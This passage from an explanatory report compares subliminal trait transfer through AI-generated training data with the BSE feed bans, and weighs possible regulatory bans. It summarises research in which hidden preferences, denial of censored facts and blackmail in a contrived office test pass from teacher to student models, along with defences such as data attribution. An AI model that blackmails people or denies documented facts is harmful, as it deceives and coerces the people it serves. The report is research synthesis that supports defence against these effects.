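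They were probably wrong about the cause. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier comparison had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. Whole-model training also worked but needed far more data. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

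Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer without LoRA, in a much smaller model.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only when the test resembles the training, and this finding has held up better. They used Qwen's default opening instruction while training student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 12.9% without it, not much above the untrained model's 8.9%. A developer could therefore test a model under one set of conditions, find nothing, and release it into other conditions where the trait appears.

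The dispute also shows that nobody can certify a dataset as safe from its contents alone. The same lists of numbers had almost no effect under one training method and a very strong effect under another. Feng and colleagues conclude that auditors of synthetic data should consider how a developer will use it.

### Transfer between different models

If subliminal learning worked only between copies of one model, developers could prevent it by not training on outputs from models with the same base as their own. Tang and colleagues tested whether this limit holds, using small models whose full training history is public. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student in the control group, and measured how much those students' preferences had changed.

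| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model design | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs, but it is usually much weaker. The right-hand column also makes transfer in the lower rows look stronger than it was, because it omits the large majority of students, which did not exceed the controls. For the smallest models, the strongest cross-model results often came after unusually long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

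The gap between same-model and cross-model transfer largely disappeared when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, as well as its finished text. Preferences then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the preferences are less well hidden in these probabilities than in the numbers, because the probabilities also cover animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of training, transfer fell sharply. An outsider who copies a chatbot's answers usually can't see the full probabilities, but a company distilling its own model can.

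Traits can also pass between different models through ordinary text. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined unwanted habits in the commercial model Gemini 3 Flash, including doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived office scenario. The researchers trained the base version of this model on 10,000 answers from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both habits appeared. The habits did not appear when the researchers trained it on answers that another developer had used to train its own model.

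Deleting the prompts that mentioned dates barely changed the confusion about the year, and deleting the role-playing prompts barely changed the blackmail. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed both habits. The researchers think subliminal learning in the strict sense is an unlikely cause, because the two Gemini models started from different initial weights.

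In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) reproduced the pattern with models from different companies. He trained a small Meta model on answers from Qwen3.5, which often denies documented facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors. He filtered out the answers that touched on such subjects, only four of about 20,000. The Meta model still denied about 35% of the facts in the test, up from about 1% before training. Other habits passed on less completely. Training on answers from a model that resorted to blackmail in nearly every test raised one student model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but did not raise another's.

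Traits probably pass between models in at least two ways. One relies on patterns that mainly affect models with the same base, and may leave nothing for a reader to find. The other relies on faint clues in the content, which a different model can also learn from. In *phantom transfer*, a bias passes between model families through filtered ordinary text, and Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find traces of the bias by reading the data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) recovers the topic of the bias with simple software that compares the meanings of words. Conmy leaves open which explanation fits his own results.

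Requiring a record of which base model produced the data would address the first kind of transfer, much as the rule against feeding a species to itself addressed BSE, but it would do little about the second kind.

### Removing the data responsible

Data attribution seems to offer a way round the problem of invisible traits. It estimates how far a training example moved the model towards a particular answer, regardless of the example's content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three versions of it on three models, with three favourite animals for each.

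The best version worked well for a Qwen student that had acquired a preference for dogs. The 30% of number lists with the highest scores reproduced the whole effect, and removing the high-scoring lists brought the preference below its original level. The method worked less well for elephants on the same model. On another model, ranking whole lists was almost useless for every animal except the dog. The researchers found no consistent reason for these differences.

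Scoring individual tokens (words, numbers or pieces of them) was more reliable than scoring whole lists. The most informative tokens were those where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. These made up about 10% of the data, so the harmful part may be concentrated, as BSE infectivity was in the brain and spinal cord. But identifying them requires several comparison teachers, which outsiders rarely have. For attribution, the developer also has to name the trait before the software can score anything.

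Newer methods try to remove that requirement or to act during training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identifies and blocks a hidden trait without prior knowledge of it, though the experiments used a single model and the method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, cut the share of malicious responses passed to a student from 29.55% to 6.45% by restricting how training could change the model, with little loss of accuracy on its main task. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, could identify the trait from the numbers inside a single trained student for nearly every student they tested. These results all date from autumn 2026, and none yet shows that a method works on a large commercial model with an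 unknown harmful trait.

### How large a dose it takes

A piece of infected brainstem smaller than a peppercorn could give a calf BSE. The number experiments used the equivalent of far larger doses. All of the student's further training data, usually 10,000 examples or more, came from the teacher, which is like feeding a calf nothing but contaminated meal.

The variety of the training data mattered as well as the quantity. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists 40 times. Those with larger add-ons acquired less of the trait than similar students that had seen 25,800 different lists twice. This suggests that a few stray outputs from one model, copied many times across the web, would pass on this kind of trait poorly.

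In other settings, much less data was enough. Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts with a few hundred when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. At Google DeepMind, replacing the answers to 89 of 10,000 prompts with Gemini's raised the rate of blackmail, although the researchers describe the blackmail results as noisy. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that a small, roughly fixed number of documents written to cause harm can affect models of different sizes. That finding isn't about hidden traits, but it is the closest parallel in AI to the small infectious doses of BSE.

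No general figure exists for a safe dose. Most experiments on hidden traits used the teacher's data alone, whereas on the web it is mixed with data from other sources. In one set of tests, mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect. Vo and colleagues still consider it an open question whether traits fade, interfere with one another or reinforce one another when a model learns from many others.

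### Where the comparison with infection fails

Prions multiply inside the animal, so a cow could supply far more infectious material than it had eaten. Hidden traits seem to weaken as they pass from model to model. Vo and colleagues trained three chains of ten models, each model on numbers written by the one before. The first teacher in each of these chains mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about animals. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, the filter left very few usable lists, and the trait did not reach the first student.

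Repeated training on ordinary documents gave similar results. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials of this kind. These results make a runaway epidemic less likely, but a trait could still spread widely. A cow's remains can go into only so much feed, whereas one popular model can supply training data for thousands of others, each of which might have the trait in a weaker form. Vo and colleagues also started every generation in their chains from a fresh copy of the base model, so the trait could not accumulate. Some companies instead train each version from the last, which could change the outcome.

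BSE always killed the animals that developed it, but some traits that models inherit are harmless, such as a preference for owls. Developers use distillation to pass on traits they want, so a ban on all inherited traits would remove the benefit along with the harm. Developers can also counteract a trait during training. When Conmy added honest answers to 660 questions about China to the training data, the share of facts that the student denied fell from more than 30% to about 5%.

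Testing is also easier, at least for a known trait. A developer can put thousands of questions to a model before release, while the usual BSE tests needed brain tissue from a dead animal. But a clean result may be misleading. When Vo and colleagues removed the default opening instruction, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether, though their internal values were still shifted in the same direction as the original teacher's. Adding each model's shift to an untouched copy of the base model made the copy mention owls, even without the instruction. At the strongest setting, the copies did so in 19% of answers on average across the three chains.

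Those models resemble infected cattle that still look healthy, except that nobody knows whether the models can pass their trait on. The measurement that revealed the shift also required the original teachers for comparison, and a company that buys synthetic data or collects it from the web will rarely have them.

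## Banning the practice outright

British officials faced a similar problem with cattle feed in 1988. They could not test a live cow for BSE, and they had no reliable way to detect cattle protein in feed. So they made it illegal to feed ruminants (cud-chewing animals such as cattle, sheep and goats) any meal made from other ruminants, rather than trying to separate dangerous meal from safe meal. Britain and the European Union then widened the ban three times, largely because meat and bone meal (MBM) kept reaching cattle.

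| Start | Where | Protein covered | Animals protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Britain | Ruminant | Ruminants |
| 1994 | European Union | Mammalian | Ruminants |
| 1996 | Britain | Mammalian MBM | All farmed animals |
| August 1997 | United States and Canada | Most mammalian | Ruminants |
| January 2001 | European Union | Most processed animal protein | All farmed animals |

### From cattle feed to all farm feed

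By the end of 1987 the agriculture ministry had concluded that meat and bone meal (MBM) was spreading BSE. Its vets had compared affected herds and found that feed was the only thing they had in common. But nobody had yet infected a cow through feed in an experiment, and nobody knew how small a dose could cause infection or whether people could catch the disease. The government imposed the ban in July 1988, at first only until the end of that year, then extended it and later made it permanent.

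Six other European countries brought in their own bans between August 1989 and December 1990. Belgium, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain had no feed controls until the EU acted in 1994, according to a written answer by the minister Lord Whitty, published by the UK Parliament in 2002. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* (Boqvist, Söderqvist and Vågsholm, 2018) attributes the delay to the long incubation period of BSE. Cattle infected on the continent had not yet fallen ill, so governments there treated the disease as a British problem.

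The EU's 1994 feed ban covered all mammalian protein because inspectors could not easily tell cooked cattle protein from cooked pig protein. Under a narrower ban, a mill accused of using cattle meal could have said that the meal came from pigs.

In 1996 Britain banned mammalian MBM from feed for all farmed animals, including pigs and poultry, which had not caught BSE from feed. The ban followed the government's announcement in March that BSE was the likely cause of a new human disease. By then vets had seen BSE in thousands of cattle born after the 1988 ban, and feeding experiments had shown that less than a gram of infected brain could infect a calf. The aim was to remove the meal from mills and farms where it could mix with cattle feed. From August 1996 it was an offence to keep MBM where livestock feed was made or stored, and the government collected what was left.

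The EU adopted a similar rule in December 2000, weeks after Germany and Spain found their first home-grown cases. It covered more kinds of animal protein than the British rule but still allowed fishmeal, gelatine and a mineral supplement made from bones in feed for animals other than ruminants (Heres, Brus and Hagenaars, 2008, *Spatial analysis of BSE cases in the Netherlands*). Boqvist and colleagues describe the measures of this period as draconian but, in retrospect, necessary.

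The United States and Canada banned most mammalian protein from ruminant feed in 1997, six years before BSE was found in an animal born in either country. They never extended the ban to all farmed animals. American mills can still put cattle meal in pig and chicken feed, and pure pork meal in cattle feed, although both countries later banned the riskiest cattle tissues from all animal feed. Together they have found fewer than 30 home-grown cases, but that is weak evidence for the narrower ban because North America had few infected cattle to begin with. Some of the Canadian cases were in cattle born after 1997, so contaminated feed still reached some cattle there too.

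### How banned meal still reached cattle

The 1988 ban took effect about five weeks after the government made the order. Ministers allowed this time so that manufacturers and merchants could sell the feed they already had, and calves went on eating it legally. Some mills and merchants kept selling it after the deadline, and the BSE Inquiry concluded that they did so deliberately. Farmers also used up feed they had already bought, and many had little way of knowing whether it contained ruminant protein.

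According to *BSE*, a Farmers Weekly report on the Inquiry's findings (Driver, 2000), about 24,000 cattle born after the ban became infected before the end of 1989, or roughly 300 a week. At that rate, the five-week grace period would account for about 1,600 more. The true number could be higher, because more calves were eating MBM before the deadline than after it, or lower, because farmers would have used up their old stocks anyway.

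Cattle born in the 1990s also fell ill, and cattle born after the ban eventually accounted for more than 40,000 cases, over a fifth of the 181,138 that *Surveillance of Transmissible Spongiform Encephalopathy in Great Britain* (2024) records since 1986. Old feed can't explain most of the later cases, since few farmers keep calf feed for years.

Cross-contamination in the mills did more damage than old stock. Before the ban, only about a fifth of MBM went into cattle feed. The rest went into feed for pigs, poultry and pets, which stayed legal. Many mills used the same mixers and conveyors for all these feeds. If a mill mixed two tonnes of pig feed containing 5% MBM and 1% of the batch stayed in the machinery, the next batch would pick up 20 kilograms of pig feed, including a kilogram of MBM. In a two-tonne batch of cattle feed, that is half a gram per kilogram. Almost all of that meal would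 come from healthy animals, but over thousands of batches some would come from infected ones.

Diluting the meal in this way did not make it safe. In *Quantifying BSE control by calculating the basic reproduction ratio R0*, de Koeijer, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2003) assume that each infectious particle has the same tiny chance of infecting an animal, however few the animal eats. At low doses, the expected number of infections then depends only on the total amount of infectious material that cattle eat, so spreading it over a hundred herds instead of one does not change that number. They call this a worst case, because there may be a dose too small to infect anything. Officials, however, had assumed that small doses were safe. Lord Phillips, who led the Inquiry, thought the biggest single factor in the spread of BSE was the failure to realise how little infected material it took to infect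 an animal.

The Dutch epidemic was small enough for researchers to look for individual mills. The Netherlands banned ruminant meal from ruminant feed in 1989, yet 68 of the 69 cases it found from 2001 to 2004 were in cattle born in 1991 or later, partly because few cows born in the 1980s were still alive to be tested. But 32 of the 69 were born in 1996 alone, seven years after the ban, which is stronger evidence that infections continued. An earlier Dutch study found that these infections came mainly from pig or poultry feed that got into cattle feed.

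Heres and colleagues found that 20 of the cattle with BSE born in 1996 came from farms in one part of the eastern Netherlands. One mill had supplied 11 of those 20 farms, but only one of the 12 farms elsewhere that had a case born in the same year. They do not treat this as proof that the mill caused the cluster, because a mill sells more feed near its own premises. However, an earlier study had already placed the mill in a higher-risk group of producers. None of the 82 Dutch farms with BSE had more than one case, which is consistent with traces of infected meal spread thinly through a large amount of feed. In Switzerland, cases born after the ban were more common where farmers kept more pigs, and there is some evidence of the same pattern in France.

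The Netherlands made mills separate their production of ruminant feed in 1999. Britain had achieved a similar result in 1996 by removing the meal from farms altogether. Fewer than 200 British cattle born after August 1996 have developed BSE, compared with more than 40,000 born between the first ban and that date. The stricter ban was only partly responsible for this drop, because the number of infected cattle had already fallen a long way and abattoirs had begun to remove risk tissues properly. The ban also did not end the disease completely. The UK government's *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies* records one case of the epidemic type in 2024, in a Scottish cow born some 20 years after the ban on all farm feed.

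### How much a ban has to block

A ban can leak and still end an epidemic, provided each infected animal infects fewer than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. Boqvist and colleagues put it at 15 to 20 for BSE in Britain before controls. If a ban blocks a share *b* of transmission and the original number is *R*, each infected cow goes on to infect *R*(1 − *b*) others. This is less than one only if

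*b* > 1 − 1/*R*.

The ban has to block more than 93.3% of transmission if *R* = 15, and more than 95% if *R* = 20. The table starts with 1,000 infected cattle and uses *R* = 15. A generation is the time from one cow's infection to the infections it causes through feed, which is four to five years.

| Transmission blocked | New infections per infected cow | Newly infected in the next generation | Newly infected in the third generation |
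|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1,500 | about 3,400 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 750 | about 420 |
| 99% | 0.15 | 150 | about 3 |

A ban can therefore fail even if most farmers and mills obey it. At 90% compliance the epidemic still grows, but so slowly that for several years a government might think the ban had worked.

De Koeijer and colleagues made their own estimate of how many cattle each infected cow went on to infect, based on the amount of infectious material in a cow, how much of it survived rendering and how much of the meal went to cattle. They got 14 for Britain in 1986, with an upper limit of 25, and 19 when they adjusted the calculation to match the growth in reported cases. By 1991 the figure had fallen to 0.1. The feed ban could not have done this alone, because in their calculation the share of MBM that cattle ate fell from 20% to 2%, which would have brought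 14 down only to about 1.4. The rest of the fall came from the rule that kept brains, spinal cords and other risk tissues out of rendering. The 2% is an estimate, so the 1.4 is uncertain too, but the ban on its own would probably have brought the figure close to 1, the level below which an epidemic dies out, and may have left it above that.

Even a reproduction number of 0.1 means many new cases if enough animals are already infected. If the 37,280 cattle reported with BSE in 1992 had each infected 0.1 others on average, about 3,700 more would have caught the disease. The thousands of cases in cattle born in the early 1990s are therefore compatible with an epidemic that was dying out. *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) cases born after the total feed ban*, a review by the European Food Safety Authority, calls the feed bans very successful but notes that the British epidemic declined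 more slowly than expected.

How strict a ban must be also depends on the other barriers. Dutch renderers mostly used higher pressure and temperature, and de Koeijer and colleagues estimate that about 1% of infectivity survived Dutch rendering, compared with 10% in Britain. On those figures, the Dutch reproduction number was about 0.7 before any ban, so BSE would probably have died out there once the country stopped importing infected animals and feed.

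### Acting before proof

The British government banned ruminant protein without experimental proof that feed caused BSE. Waiting for that proof would have allowed many more infections. If researchers had begun feeding infected brain to calves in July 1988, calves given 100 grams would not have fallen ill before early 1991, and those given one gram not before spring 1992. In the early years, reported cases doubled about every 13 months. Had infections kept growing at that pace, there would have been five times as many each month by early 1991 as in July 1988, and eleven times as many by spring 1992.

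A mistaken ban, by contrast, would have cost little. Farmers could have bought soya and other plant protein instead, at a higher price and with some loss of milk, and the government could have lifted the ban if the evidence had pointed to another cause. This is the usual argument for the precautionary principle, under which a government may act on incomplete evidence when waiting could allow serious or irreversible harm. In 2000 the European Commission set out conditions for using the principle. Among other things, a measure should be proportionate to the risk, and governments should review it as evidence comes in.

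Britain acted early but enforced the ban as if the danger were small. Officials didn't know how many cattle were infected or how little meal could infect a cow, and Lord Phillips thought they would have enforced the rules quite differently if they had known. That uncertainty justified an early ban, and it was also a reason to close the mills' shared lines and collect old feed at once, but the government did neither until 1996.

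The precautionary case for banning training on model outputs is weaker. A developer can measure a loss of quality before releasing a model, so waiting for evidence does not take five years. Hidden traits are a stronger reason to act early, because tests can miss them, but in the experiments so far they have usually faded as they passed from model to model, unlike an infection that doubles every 13 months. The most lasting harm may be to the supply of human writing, because nobody can now label all the machine-written pages already on the web. Keeping good copies of older human text would guard against that at low cost, without a ban.

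The cost of a mistaken ban is also higher. Dairy farmers had soya, whereas AI developers have no comparable substitute for synthetic data.

### The bans companies already impose

Many people who use commercial AI models have already agreed not to train certain other models on the outputs. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with its own, and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. Their purpose is commercial, since a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and a rival that trains on its outputs, a method called distillation, can copy some of its abilities for the price of those outputs.

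In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to turn a small Meta language model into a passable assistant called Alpaca. They allowed only non-commercial use of it, partly because of OpenAI's terms. The terms therefore had some effect on a university team that had published exactly what it did, but a company that keeps its training data secret is much harder to hold to such terms. AI companies now accuse rivals of breaking them on a large scale.

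These clauses bind only people who have accepted them. If a customer posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum and a crawler collects it, the developer who later trains on that page may never have accepted the chatbot owner's terms. Copyright is unlikely to prevent this training either. OpenAI's terms give customers any rights the company has in the outputs, and the United States Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produced without enough human authorship.

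A company can also drop such a clause when its interests change. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, forbade developers to use the model's outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family. A year later, with Llama 3.1, Meta allowed this on condition that the new model's name began with "Llama". The Chinese company DeepSeek expressly permitted distillation when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Neither company presented the change as a judgement about safety, and both gain when other developers build on their models.

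Private bans are poorly suited to the risks of training on model outputs. They stop competitors from training on a company's outputs but let the company do so itself, even though hidden traits pass most reliably between copies of the same model. A similar feed ban would let farmers feed their dead cattle to their own herds and only forbid them from selling the meal to other farms.

### A ban on a model family's own outputs

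The rule closest to the 1988 feed ban would prohibit developers from training a model on the outputs of any model built from the same base model. It would apply to anyone who does the training, including the largest companies and a two-person firm that downloads a free model and adapts it.

A breach would be easy to define when a developer generates the data on purpose, since the developer knows which model produced it, but harder when the data comes from someone else. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they shared a starting point, but an outsider could not have been sure of this before running the experiment. Providers would have to publish which of their models are related, or customers could break the rule with no way to find out.

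The rule would have at least three gaps. A model family's own outputs would return to its training data through the open web, mixed with everything else. Traits can also pass between unrelated models, as they did in Conmy's experiments. And two companies could train on each other's outputs, so that each obeyed the rule while its own material came back through the other's model. North American feed law leaves a similar path open, since pigs can eat cattle meal and cattle can eat pork meal, but pigs do not seem to catch BSE from feed and so probably do not pass it back to cattle. Another company's language model could pass traits back much more readily.

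The greater problem is that the ban, taken literally, would forbid reinforcement learning, the main method companies now use to teach models to do mathematics, write code and use other software. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The ban would apply because the attempts are all the model's own output. It would also forbid the simpler practice of training a model on whichever of its own solutions pass an automatic check.

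A regulator could exempt outputs that have passed an independent check. The rule would then no longer be an outright ban, and its effectiveness would depend on the quality of the check.

### A ban on all model outputs

The equivalent of the EU's 2001 ban would be a rule that no developer may train a model on material that an AI model produced. In practice, companies that sell training data and organisations that collect web pages would have to comply too, because developers would demand guarantees from them.

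Deciding what counts as a breach would be very difficult. Machine translations, automatic captions and text that software extracts from scanned documents are all model outputs in the ordinary sense, and so is a paragraph that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. A rule that covered all of these would exclude a large part of ordinary digital text. Limiting it to "mostly" machine-written text would require a cutoff that no reader could check.

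The regulator would also have to decide whether a developer can break the rule by accident. Estimates of the AI-written share of English web pages in summer 2026 range from 10% to about 33%, so a ban that covers accidental use would put every developer who trains on recent web text in breach. Banning only knowing use would give developers a reason not to check their data, just as a mill owner in 1989 was safer not asking what feed was left in the mixer.

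One version of a ban would be fairly easy to enforce. Developers could use text from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and newer text only with evidence that a person wrote it. Some machine-written text is older than that, but there is far less of it. The resulting models would know little about recent events, laws, medicines or software. News publishers and others who can prove that people write their material could charge a great deal for it. Established companies would gain a further advantage over newcomers.

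A ban would not keep all model outputs out of training data. A developer might pay people to write fresh examples, and some of them would paste in a chatbot's answers. Developers abroad could ignore the rule and offer their models to the same customers. Most current models have also already learned from model outputs, which poses a problem like that of the old feed left on farms. A government could let companies keep using those models, so that the ban would take effect only as they were replaced, or it could order companies to withdraw them and retrain from older data, which would be far more disruptive than collecting meal from farms.

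A partly effective ban would do more good for AI training data than it did for cattle, at least for quality. There is no equivalent of the 93% threshold. In Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve model, synthetic data does limited harm while it makes up less than half of each new batch, so a ban that cut the share from 75% to 40% would bring most of the benefit of a fully effective one.

Hidden traits could behave more like an infection. If developers trained 1,000 later models on one popular model's outputs and 1% of them acquired an unwanted trait, the reproduction number would be 10, and a ban would have to block more than 90% of transfers for the trait to die out. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also counts every affected model equally, but the trait has usually been weaker in each new generation, and a barely detectable preference for owls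 is much less serious than BSE.

The total ban would end nearly every useful form of training on model outputs. Developers could not distil a large model into one small enough to run on a phone, or generate artificial patient records so that researchers need not share real ones. They would also lose reinforcement learning, unless the law treated a model's scored attempts as something other than training data. The EU could accept the loss of MBM in 2001 because farmers had other feed. If one government imposed this ban alone, its AI companies would probably fall behind those in other countries within a year or two.

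### A ban for high-risk uses

A narrower rule would protect the people most exposed to a faulty model: *no provider may sell a model for a listed high-risk use if its training data included model outputs.* The list could come from existing law, such as the EU's AI Act, which already names high-risk uses including sorting job applications, judging whether someone should get credit, and some kinds of police work. Providers that sell systems for these uses would have to comply, while most developers of games, writing aids and shopping assistants could ignore the rule.

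Whether the provider had broken the rule would depend on how much earlier training the term "training data" covers. A company that sells software for sorting hospital patients usually takes a general base model and trains it further on medical records. If the rule covers only the company's own training, the base model may still have been trained on model outputs. Shared feed mills had the same problem, because one mixer supplied cattle, pigs and chickens, just as one base model supplies hospitals, banks and games companies.

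If the rule also covers the base model, any developer that wants to sell to hospitals has to keep model outputs out of all its training data, just as it would under a total ban. Most would probably give up the hospital market instead, since it is worth much less to them than the general market.

People could also get around the rule without any developer breaking it. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot about a patient is using a general model for a high-risk purpose, like a farmer who gives pig feed to calves because it is in the shed. The provider has not sold the model for that purpose, so a ban on sales would not cover the doctor's use. Hospitals would need their own rules for staff.

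This ban would prevent fewer useful applications than the other two, but some of them are in fields such as rare diseases, where real examples are scarce and synthetic data is most likely to help. A hospital with 40 scans of an unusual tumour, for example, would have to train on those alone, rather than adding several hundred realistic variations produced by a model.

The Dutch responded to the problem of shared mills by separating production. A government could similarly ask for a separate base model for listed uses, trained only on material with a known human source. Such a model would be expensive because few customers would share the cost, and it would be trained on far less data than general models. Unless the government paid for enough good human data, the permitted model might miss more tumours than the one a hospital was not allowed to buy.

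## Narrower rules on risk tissues, processing and permitted uses

A total ban treats all meat and bone meal (MBM) alike, although most of it came from healthy animals. Governments also wrote narrower rules that sorted slaughter waste by risk. Abattoirs had to remove the most infectious tissues, renderers had to cook the rest to a set standard, and only certain animals could be fed the resulting meal. These rules let part of the trade continue, but they worked only where abattoirs and renderers kept the different materials apart.

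### Brains and spinal cords

Specified risk material means the tissues that carry most BSE infectivity. In a cow with symptoms, about 90% of the infectivity is in the brain and spinal cord, which together weigh less than a kilogram. An abattoir that removes them from every animal loses little meat and gets rid of most of the danger, even though it cannot tell which animals are infected.

The British government banned these tissues and a few others, then called specified bovine offal, from human food in November 1989. They stayed legal in feed for pigs, poultry and pets until September 1990, when the government extended the ban to all animal feed. It did so because a pig had developed the disease after researchers injected it with infected brain. Ministers wanted to protect pigs, but the rule had more potential to protect cattle, because traces of pig feed were still getting into cattle feed.

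The BSE Inquiry called the 1990 rule unenforceable. Once a worker had tipped a brain into a bin of mixed offal, an inspector could not easily prove that it was there, and nobody could tell from the finished meal what the renderer had cooked. Enforcement improved only in 1995, when a national Meat Hygiene Service took over inspection from local councils in April and new rules in August tightened the separation and recording of the offal. Government vets also visited abattoirs unannounced and found serious failures, including pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

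Such lapses matter because most of the infectivity is in a small amount of tissue. Removing the brain and spinal cord from every animal would leave about 10% of the infectivity, but if abattoirs missed one animal in five, 28% would remain.

On de Koeijer and colleagues' figures, the offal rule would explain a fall in new infections per infected cow from about 1.4 to 0.1 by 1991. Abattoirs would have had to remove about 93% of the infectivity to achieve this, which is hard to reconcile with what the vets found four years later. If abattoirs had missed one animal in five, the figure would have fallen only to about 0.4. The epidemic would still have died out, but more slowly, and the real epidemic did decline more slowly than experts expected.

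The European Union took longer. It adopted a ban on the use of risk tissues in July 1997, postponed it four times and replaced it in June 2000, according to *Community legislation on BSE*. It added cattle intestines in December 2000 and the vertebral column in March 2001, when BSE cases on the continent were close to their peak.

### The cooking standard

The EU set its first rules for rendering ruminant waste in 1994 and required pressure cooking for waste from all mammals in 1996. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1069/2009* (2009), the main EU law on animal by-products, still contains the standard. A plant has to grind the material into pieces no larger than 50 millimetres, then keep their core above 133 °C for at least 20 uninterrupted minutes at a pressure of at least 3 bar. An inspector can check this from the plant's temperature and pressure records, without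 testing for prions.

No rendering method in use ever destroyed the agent completely, and a rough calculation shows why that mattered. A cow's brain weighs about 450 grams. If all of it were as infectious as the brainstem in the British feeding experiments, it would contain about 3,000 doses, each with a 50% chance of infecting a calf that ate it. By de Koeijer and colleagues' estimates, British rendering would leave 300 of these doses and Dutch rendering 30. A process that destroyed 99.9% of the agent would still leave three.

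Pressure cooking is therefore a useful extra barrier, but it does not make infected material safe. EU law reflects this by requiring operators to burn the remains of cattle with confirmed BSE, even if they have pressure-cooked them first.

### Three categories of waste

The 2009 regulation divides animal by-products into three categories according to risk. The main entries are as follows.

| Category | Examples | Main permitted uses |
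|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | Animals with confirmed or suspected BSE, specified risk material, dead pets and zoo animals | Burning as waste or fuel; landfill after pressure cooking for some materials |
| 2 | Pigs and poultry that died on the farm, manure, anything not listed elsewhere | Fertiliser and biogas, often after pressure cooking; burning |
| 3 (lowest risk) | Unused parts of animals that passed inspection for human food, feathers, unsold food | Farm feed, pet food, fertiliser and biogas |

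A mixture takes the category of its riskiest ingredient, so a renderer can't change the category of dangerous waste by diluting it with safe waste. Meal and other products normally keep the category of the material they came from. Anything the lists don't mention falls into Category 2, which keeps it out of ordinary farm feed. The EU can move a material to a different category only after a scientific institution has assessed the risk.

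The EU calls protein meal made from Category 3 material "processed animal protein". Farmers may not feed even this meal to land animals of the species it came from, and a similar rule covers farmed fish. *Animal protein in pig and poultry feed*, from the French food safety agency ANSES, explains that a prion disease can multiply when products from an infected animal go into feed for its own species. The rule therefore also gives some protection against an undiscovered prion disease of pigs or chickens.

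The regulation allows some exceptions. Fur farmers may feed their animals material from the same species under certain conditions, and national authorities can let conservationists feed carcasses containing risk material to vultures. The EU may also set thresholds for tiny amounts of banned protein that a mill could not reasonably avoid.

### What the controls cost

By September 2000 Britain had slaughtered 4.7 million cattle, about 26 for every case of BSE it has recorded. Most were healthy animals over 30 months old that the government paid farmers to destroy so that nobody would eat them. The Scottish Government's *Livestock Feed Controls in Scotland review Partial Business and Regulatory Impact Assessment* gives the number culled as just over 180,000. That is close to the number of recorded cases, so the figure probably leaves out the healthy animals.

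EU renderers had made about three million tonnes of MBM a year. After January 2001, the feed ban meant that many of them had to pay someone to burn meal they had previously sold. The ban also stopped food producers from selling leftover sweets and desserts containing cattle gelatine as pig feed, and an estimated 100,000 tonnes of such food a year went for disposal, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/1372* (2021).

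Farmers replaced the lost protein mainly with soya, much of it imported. An industry representative quoted by Poultry News says pig and poultry protein produces 20% to 25% of the greenhouse gas emissions of soya meal. Most of that saving comes from avoided deforestation, so it would be smaller for soya grown on long-established farmland.

### Reopening the feed market

The EU called its December 2000 ban temporary, but it removed the time limit in 2003 and did not substantially ease the ban until 2013. In 2010, national governments had agreed that pig protein could be fed to poultry, and poultry protein to pigs, only once laboratories could reliably tell the species apart in feed and the risk had been analysed.

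In 2012 the EU's reference laboratory approved a DNA test for ruminant material, and in 2013 the EU allowed pig and poultry protein in feed for farmed fish. Tests for pig and poultry material followed. In September 2021 the EU allowed pig protein in poultry feed, poultry protein in pig feed, and insect protein in both. It also allowed cattle gelatine and collagen in feed for non-ruminants. The European feed manufacturers' association, FEFAC, says in *Re-authorisation of non-ruminant Processed Animal Proteins (PAP) in non-ruminant feed* (2021) that the change took more than four years of discussion. France and Ireland abstained in the vote, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states give green light to reintroduction of processed animal proteins*.

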